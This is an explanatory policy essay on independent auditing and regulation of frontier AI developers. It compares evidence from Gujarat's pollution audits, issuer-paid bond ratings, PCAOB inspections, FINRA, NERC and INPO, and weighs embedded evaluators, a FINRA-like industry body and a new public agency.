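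The researchers tested all parts of the reform as one package, so it is unclear how much each contributed. There is some evidence that the accuracy bonuses helped, because reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped when they began. But every auditor in the scheme became eligible at the same time, so something else that changed then could explain the jump. There is also some evidence that back-checks helped, because auditors who had recently had one became more accurate at plants outside the reform.

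Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the reform depends on the others. An auditor paid a higher fee could still invent readings if nobody rechecked them, and plants would still seek out lenient auditors if back-checks were introduced without random assignment.

They tentatively estimate costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300, and warn that a two-year study could not show whether auditors and back-checkers would eventually collude. The reformed system Gujarat adopted in 2015 shows that an industry can pay for its own audits without deciding who gets the money. The plants pay a fixed price, and software now assigns the auditors at random, so officials don't choose them either.

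### When bond issuers began to pay

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but in 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and S&P did the same in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) used the gap between these dates to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds.

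Moody's gave bonds higher ratings than S&P did when only Moody's charged issuers. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose to match Moody's. They rose by about 20% of a rating category on average, as if one bond in five had moved up a full category, and only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a good rating. A healthier economy would not explain the rise in S&P's ratings, because it should have raised Moody's ratings of the same bonds too.

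*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (Bonsall, 2014) views the same change more favourably. It finds that agencies that charged issuers became more accurate and timely predictors of default, compared with agencies that charged investors. Bonsall attributes this to companies sharing more private information with an agency they have a contract with. Both findings can be true, since an agency could become slightly too generous to its clients and still get better at telling strong ones from weak ones.

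AI auditors face the same tension between independence and access. A developer will show more to an auditor it trusts, which is a reasonable argument for letting developers choose their own auditors. That argument is much weaker if the law guarantees auditors access regardless of who chooses them.

Other payers have interests as well. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports that an agency's ratings can be biased towards the positions its investor clients hold, though less so when the rated company has sophisticated investors. A government that paid for AI audits might likewise want a harsh report on a company it was quarrelling with.

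The problem is worse when rating agencies also sell other services to the companies they rate. In India, agencies that did this rated those companies' securities about 0.3 notches higher than other agencies did. Within the same rating category, companies that had bought such services defaulted more often, so the higher ratings did not reflect lower risk.

### Inspecting the accountants

After Enron and other accounting scandals, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. Until then, accounting firms had reviewed one another. Companies still hire and pay their auditors, so this reform gives some idea of what rechecking can do without the other changes made in Gujarat.

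Some foreign governments did not let the PCAOB inspect auditors in their countries. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (2016) compares those auditors with auditors the PCAOB could inspect, looking at foreign clients listed in the United States. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might not survive, and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. The two groups did not differ in this way before inspections began.

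*Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (Defond and Lennox, 2017) found that when inspectors reported more faults in an audit firm's work on internal controls, the firm responded by giving its clients more adverse opinions. This finding is encouraging for AI, because checking whether a developer follows its own safety procedures is much like auditing a company's controls.

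Investors seem to have noticed the change. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2019), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, measured how strongly share prices react when a company's profit differs from analysts' forecasts. The reaction grew by almost 20% after inspections began, so a surprise that once moved a share price by 5% would now move it by nearly 6%. For large audit firms, the study compared client companies with foreign companies whose auditors were outside the first inspections. For small firms, it used the phasing-in of inspections over three years.

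This result measures trust, which can rise faster than accuracy. Two of the three researchers had also held positions at the PCAOB, although it did not fund the study. The evidence on auditors' behaviour is therefore the better reason to think inspection works.

### What an AI audit can establish

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues proposed a system of private auditors for frontier developers, with secure access to non-public information. The auditors might interview staff and examine a model's internals, records of how the company used its computing power, and minutes of safety decisions. Many of the co-authors work for organisations that evaluate, certify or insure AI, so they have an interest in this market's growth.

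Such an audit can show fairly reliably whether a company follows its stated procedures. Suppose a developer promises a safety review before every change to its internal systems and makes 1,000 changes a year. If it skipped 10% of the reviews, an auditor who checked 30 changes at random would have only about a 4% chance of finding nothing wrong, because breaches that common usually show up even in a small sample.

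Auditors can also inspect a developer's security. If a hired team steals a test file, the developer has a weakness, but if the team fails, the developer may still have a weakness that the team didn't find with the time and tools it had.

Auditors can check test results too, by rerunning the developer's tests. In one respect this is easier than a back-check in Gujarat, because a developer can save an exact copy of the model it tested, while a plant's emissions might have changed before the second visit. But two honest teams may get different results if one is better at drawing out a model's abilities, and repeating the tests can't settle whether a company's managers take safety seriously.

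None of these checks can rule out a rare catastrophe, since even a hundred tests without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of nearly 3%. A company may also fully follow a safety plan that is inadequate.

Brundage and colleagues use four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much confidence an audit deserves. Level 1 is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. They recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At that level, the auditor sees more private information, takes less on trust and looks at risks across the whole company.

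Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Only a level 4 audit could rule out that the developer had deceived the auditor about something important. Until then, a clean report depends partly on the developer's honesty. Even a level 4 audit would establish only that the developer was telling the truth as far as it knew, and developers do not know how likely a catastrophe is.

An audit finding about an AI system can also become misleading within days or weeks, so the proposal would attach conditions to each finding and withdraw it once those conditions no longer hold. Auditors would monitor fast-changing systems automatically, return after a major release or a serious incident, and review matters that change more slowly, such as management, less often.

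### Laws, bills and the White House accord

Illinois is the only state with a frontier AI law that requires independent audits, which S.B. 315 makes annual from 2028. According to CSIS, California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers only to disclose whether they used an outside assessor. A Massachusetts bill would do the same. A Michigan bill would require audits but is not close to passing. The EU's AI Act does not require outside evaluation.

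Requiring annual audits is not enough to make them honest. Gujarat's old scheme also required annual audits by certified outside auditors, and nearly three in ten readings were false. In every audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited firm hired its own auditor. If developers do the same for AI audits in Illinois, they will be able to choose a lenient auditor unless someone regularly rechecks the auditors' work.

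Two California bills, in their 2025 versions, would have set rules for those who check AI systems. A.B. 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state. Like the certificates that Gujarat's auditors already held, enrolment allows a state to strike off a dishonest auditor but does not help to find one. S.B. 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models and given developers of certified models some protection in court. If developers can choose between certifiers, that protection makes a lenient certifier more valuable to them.

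The White House accord of September 2026 is weaker than a statute because nobody can enforce it in court. President Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. AP reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. A company could replace an auditor whose report it disliked without breaking any law. The Cato Institute says it is unclear which agency would judge whether companies keep such commitments, or what would count as breaking them.

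Random assignment would be harder for AI than for textile plants, because there are few frontier developers and an auditor needs time to understand each one. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year where learning about a client is expensive. A state could therefore assign each developer an auditor chosen at random from a list of qualified auditors for, say, three years, and charge the developer a fixed fee.

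The small number of AI developers also strengthens the case for not letting them choose their own auditors. A Gujarat audit team could work for up to 15 plants a year and survive losing one, whereas a specialist AI auditor with two clients would lose half its income if one left.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties. They also want standard contracts that stop companies from shopping around, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and a body like the PCAOB to inspect the auditors. They go less far than Gujarat did on payment, calling only for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the developer.

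| | Who picks the checker | Who pays | Who rechecks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gujarat's old system** | The plant | The plant, at a negotiated price | The regulator, in principle |
| **Gujarat experiment** | Researchers, by lot | A central pool, at a flat rate | Engineering colleges, for one reading in five |
| **Listed US companies** | The company | The company | PCAOB inspectors |
| **Brundage and colleagues' proposal** | Standard terms would limit the developer's choice | Undecided | A non-profit body with government-approved standards |
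| **Accenture at Anthropic, as reported** | Anthropic | Anthropic | Nobody, by law |

### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works at a developer all year, with almost as much access as an employee. The main advantage is that the evaluator could read the logs of an incident like the Hugging Face attack the same week, while an annual auditor would learn of it months later, perhaps only from the company's own account. Embedded evaluators can also monitor models that a developer uses internally and never releases.

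Amodei committed Anthropic to the idea in September 2026 and says the company has since begun working with embedded evaluators. He also wants them to be one of five elements of a federal law.

Evaluators who spend every day with a company's staff risk coming to see things as the staff do. The experiments on affiliation suggest this, as does the record of the Boeing employees who checked their own company's designs for the aviation regulator. Unlike the Boeing employees, an embedded evaluator has a different employer, but that helps little if the employer depends on the developer.

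The American Conservative claims that the evaluators Dario Amodei favours are tied to Anthropic. It reports that Anthropic hired the large consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. It also says that METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, gets part of its funding from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario's sister.

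The link to METR is indirect. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, and the article gives neither the share of METR's budget that came from Open Philanthropy nor an example of a METR report that favoured Anthropic. METR's account of the Hugging Face attack was unflattering to OpenAI, but because OpenAI is Anthropic's main rival, this does not show whether METR would be as frank about Anthropic.

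The Accenture contract raises a more ordinary problem, because the company under evaluation is paying the evaluator. The fee is reportedly $200 million a year, twice what a draft federal bill would give the government's own testing office. Accenture has yearly revenue of about $70 billion, so it could afford to lose the contract, while a small non-profit might not be able to. The loss would be harder on the managers who run the account. Accenture also sells services built on Anthropic's models, under a partnership the two companies announced in December 2025, and evidence from the Indian ratings suggests that such side business can make an evaluator more lenient.

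A five-year term could protect the evaluator if Anthropic could not end the contract early, because the evaluator would not have to worry about dismissal until renewal approached. An annual contract, or one that Anthropic could cancel at will, would give the evaluator much less freedom.

Defenders of the arrangement can fairly argue that while no law requires a check, some check is better than none. Amodei describes Anthropic's voluntary measures as first steps that he hopes to formalise, and in his September essay he called for developers to work with the government on permanent evaluators. Experts with no connection to any developer would be hard to find, because few people understand frontier models and many of them have worked together. A rule against every personal link might exclude everyone who is qualified. Disclosure and waiting periods would exclude fewer people, and a government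 could remove the financial tie by collecting a fee from developers and hiring the evaluators itself.

Evaluators' findings must also reach someone with the power to act on them. Brundage and colleagues note that developers now give outside evaluators access under private contracts and can influence what the evaluators publish. They propose giving full reports to a company's board and executives, redacted ones to the public, and full ones to regulators only "in some cases". In Gujarat, every audit report went to the regulator, and the plants that cut their pollution were the ones it was most likely to punish. An embedded evaluator who is allowed to report a dangerous finding only to the company's managers can warn them but cannot make them stop. A law would therefore need to let evaluators take such findings straight to a regulator and protect them from dismissal for doing so.

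## A public agency or an industry body under public supervision

An evaluator who finds something dangerous needs a regulator to report it to, and the United States has none for frontier AI. Congress could create a government agency, or it could give much of the work to a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), an industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for its members under a government supervisor. An SRO could pay experts more and update its rules faster than an agency could. But industry bodies in finance, electricity and nuclear power have needed a public regulator to deal with members who ignored them, so the government would still have to create a public regulator for AI.

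### How FINRA works

The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit body, funded by industry fees, that oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. Every brokerage firm must join, so none can escape a rule by resigning. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, puts FINRA's budget at $1.3 billion, almost as large as that of its supervisor, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

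FINRA drafts its own rules, but a major change needs public comment and the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months. Minor changes take effect as soon as FINRA publishes them, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. FINRA can fine or suspend a firm that breaks a rule, or bar it from the business. The firm can appeal inside FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

FINRA says its board has 12 seats for public governors, ten for the industry and one for the chief executive. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors. Under FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026), firms vote only for candidates in their own size category, so the biggest brokers cannot fill the small firms' seats.

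The SEC's supervision also keeps FINRA's role constitutional. Congress cannot give a private body coercive powers without government supervision, as the Cato Institute explains. In *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court concluded that FINRA probably could not expel a member through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the case. A private body that could keep an AI model off the market would probably face similar limits.

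### What Google, Hassabis and the Treasury proposed

Google's framework of June 2026 adopted FINRA's structure and called the new body a "FARO". Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, followed with a personal essay on 14 July. In his plan, developers would fund the body and at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, every frontier model, American or foreign, open or closed, would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. Most board members would be independent. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* reports that the body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew.

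Google would be one of the companies under supervision, so it has an interest in the design. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that Google's rivals Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella also praised the idea, and that even David Sacks preferred it to direct government regulation. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio understood the practical case for starting with a voluntary system but wanted a precise plan for making it compulsory.

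Days after the essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. According to the story, which Claims Journal carried as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), the White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan and President Trump had not yet seen it. It was unclear what the regulator would test or who would pay for it.

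Hassabis wanted the new body to start work before the end of the year. By early December, Congress had not passed a law to create one, and there was no public sign that Trump had adopted the Treasury plan. On 2 December, Ramzanali and Lenhart still listed an AI version of FINRA among the ideas under discussion.

### FINRA's critics and defenders

FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), owned the Nasdaq stock market. In 1994 economists reported that dealers in many large Nasdaq stocks almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them lost at least $250, compared with $125 if the gap had been one eighth. In 1996 the SEC found that the NASD had enforced its rules poorly and that dealers had too much influence over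 it. The NASD's settlement with the SEC required more public representation in its governance.

On 2 November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to let industry governors outnumber public ones by one or two seats, as Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) reports. FINRA argues that the old conflict of interest ended when it gave up Nasdaq in 2006, and that the change would add expertise to the board. But FINRA still supervises the firms that pay for it. Its bylaws and an SEC order require the public majority, and both can change without a vote in Congress. A law creating an AI body could itself require a public majority.

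Critics also call FINRA too lenient. Brad Bennett, its former enforcement chief, has said that some large brokers find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. For example, a firm that saved $3 million a year by neglecting a rule and paid a $5 million fine every four years would gain $7 million over each four-year period. FINRA can also label high-risk firms "restricted" to warn investors. In the first year it labelled none, although a consultancy that works on securities lawsuits had identified at least 13 candidates from public records. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for financial reform, sees little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately, even with the SEC overseeing it.

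Brokers have the opposite complaint. A review that FINRA commissioned made 24 recommendations in June 2026, several of which would protect firms under investigation. One would let a firm take a demand for information it considers excessive to a neutral decision-maker, according to Mondaq's *FINRA’s Review Of Its Enforcement Program*. FINRA could be both too soft on large firms and unfair to small ones, so criticism from both sides does not prove that it has the balance right.

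FINRA's best defence is that a public agency might do no better. The SEC has compared this model with alternatives several times and concluded that its expertise, flexibility and low cost outweigh the risk of capture, though the SEC was partly judging its own arrangements. FINRA missed Bernard Madoff's fraud, but so did the SEC, despite repeated complaints. Nobody has compared brokers under FINRA with similar brokers under direct government supervision, so it is unclear whether an agency would avoid the weaknesses in FINRA's record.

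### Power grids and nuclear reactors

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes rules to prevent blackouts. Utilities founded its predecessor in 1968, and for decades they could break its rules without penalty. In August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and investigators found that the Ohio utility on whose system it began had violated several of the voluntary rules. In 2005 Congress passed a law to make such rules binding. This history supports Bengio's demand for a plan, since the rules became compulsory only after a disaster.

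Even with binding powers, NERC could be slow. In February 2011, cold weather shut down many Texas power plants, and investigators found that operators had not properly protected their equipment against freezing. NERC responded with a voluntary guideline. Ten years later, a worse freeze cut power to more than 4.5 million Texas homes and businesses, and over 200 people died. A binding national standard on preparing plants for the cold took effect only in 2023. NERC has an independent board, but a new standard normally needs a two-thirds vote from industry participants before it reaches the board.

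Nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the Three Mile Island accident. No law required them to join and no agency supervises the institute, but each company feared that another's accident would ruin them all. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees describes how INPO used this fear. Its teams, which included staff from other companies, inspected and graded each plant, and chief executives learned at private meetings how their plants compared with others.

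Unplanned shutdowns of American reactors fell sharply during the 1980s, though the federal regulator, the NRC, was also tightening its own rules. Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, shows why INPO needed the NRC. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. INPO then took its complaints to the company's directors, and the top executives left.

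AI developers have some of the same reasons to police one another that nuclear operators had. Suppose a careless rival adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of an accident that would cost every other developer $50 billion in lost business. Each of them would gain $50 million a year on average by making the rival more careful. But if the accident also did $10 trillion of harm to outsiders, the public would gain $10 billion a year from the same care, so the developers would still demand too little of it. AI developers also compete more than the nuclear operators did, most of which had captive local customers and lost little by sharing what they knew.

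### Thomas's design, part by part

Thomas's July design would have independent governors outnumber industry governors by two or three, to prevent capture. The Nasdaq scandal is good evidence that a board needs outsiders, but NERC's delay suggests that they achieve less when the industry votes on a rule first. Thomas's method of choosing independent governors is also a weakness, because each new one would need the support of most industry governors as well as most independent ones. With seven independent governors and five from the industry, any three of those five could block a candidate who seemed too strict.

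In April Thomas proposed giving every company its own seat on the board. By July he wanted members to elect the industry governors, so that no company could easily push through rules that mainly hurt its rivals. Elections make sense for FINRA's 3,000 firms, but with five developers and five seats they might produce the same board as giving each developer a seat. Thomas would allow individual seats at first and require elections once membership passed a set number. To stop the leading developers from shutting out others, he would have the supervisor, not the industry body, decide which companies must join.

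A levy on companies that provide computing power would fund the body, within limits set by law. This should prevent developers from using their money as leverage over the body and Congress from underfunding it. If providers sold $200 billion of computing a year, a levy of 0.1% would raise $200 million, twice the budget proposed for CAISI, the government's testing office. The Gujarat experiment supports paying auditors from a central pool, though it tested that change together with others. The levy would not remove developers' influence entirely, because Google both sells computing power and builds frontier models.

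In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose letting AI companies pay for shared testing tools but not for writing the standards that define a safe model. They would also tie each company's contribution to guaranteed access to its models, including those it uses only internally, so that it could not quietly withdraw the money or the access.

The best-supported part of Thomas's design is the supervisor's power to write a rule itself if the industry body misses a deadline or writes an inadequate draft. Without that power, he expects the body to write one set of rules and then stop. The federal agency that supervises NERC can order it to propose a standard but, as Thomas notes, cannot penalize it for a poor response. The SEC, by contrast, can rewrite a self-regulatory organization's rules. A supervisor must still be willing to use its powers. The electricity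 regulator, for example, could have ordered a winter standard long before 2021 but did not. Thomas would also let the supervisor punish developers directly, and Peach Bottom shows how much that threat can matter.

The Cato Institute would divide the work among several private bodies, each under an agency that already knows the field, such as the health department for biological risks. Competition might lead these bodies to develop better tests, but developers might also look for the most lenient body. Divided control can also cause problems. The National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* reports that in November 2026 the SEC proposed taking over a trade-surveillance database because its 29 joint owners, all self-regulatory organizations, had made it hard to run.

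### The case for a new agency

Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency instead of relying on self-regulation. They point out that FINRA enforces laws passed by Congress and depends on nearly a century of securities regulation. AI has no comparable body of law and no equivalent of the SEC. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Framework*, Steele (2026) likewise accepts an industry body only as one part of a system.

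Their agency would require safety tests and disclosure, and also promote competition and protect personal data. A safety body run partly by developers would struggle to challenge the power some of them hold in search, cloud computing or app stores. But a broader bill would give more companies a reason to oppose it. Thomas thinks a new agency would be the hardest option to get through Congress and could take years to set up.

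Thomas also wants a law and a stronger public supervisor built around CAISI, so the two proposals differ mainly in who drafts the rules and examines the companies.

A public agency would be less exposed to capture than an industry body at the start, because developers would not vote on its rules or sit on its board. It could still be captured. Some patent examiners favoured firms that might hire them, and Japan's nuclear regulator was captured even though it was a public body. Thomas argues that a self-regulatory organisation would bring lobbying into the open, but companies with seats on its board could still lobby the supervisor in private.

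A self-regulatory organization could match AI developers' salaries, which the civil service cannot do. But Congress could also create an AI regulator that pays enough to hire experts without giving developers a vote in running it. The PCAOB, which inspects company auditors, is a non-profit outside the civil service that collects fees and pays more than the government does. The SEC appoints its board members, none of whom may work for an accounting firm.

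An SRO could probably update a technical test faster than an agency. Its advantage would be smaller on disputed rules, judging by the 12 years between the first Texas freeze and the binding standard. Blocking a model would also require government review, which takes time under either arrangement. Congress could let both kinds of regulator change minor tests immediately, with review afterwards, as FINRA does with small rule changes.

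The strongest argument for an SRO is that presidents have too much control over public agencies. After the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. CAISI has already suffered from political instability. Its director resigned in July after about three months, and Kahn reports that the administration had replaced its original choice because he once worked for Anthropic. Under Thomas's design, only the SRO's board could remove its members, so a president could not dismiss them for an unwelcome test result. But the president would still control the supervisor that approves the rules, and could pressure the companies that elect the industry governors, as the export controls on Anthropic showed.
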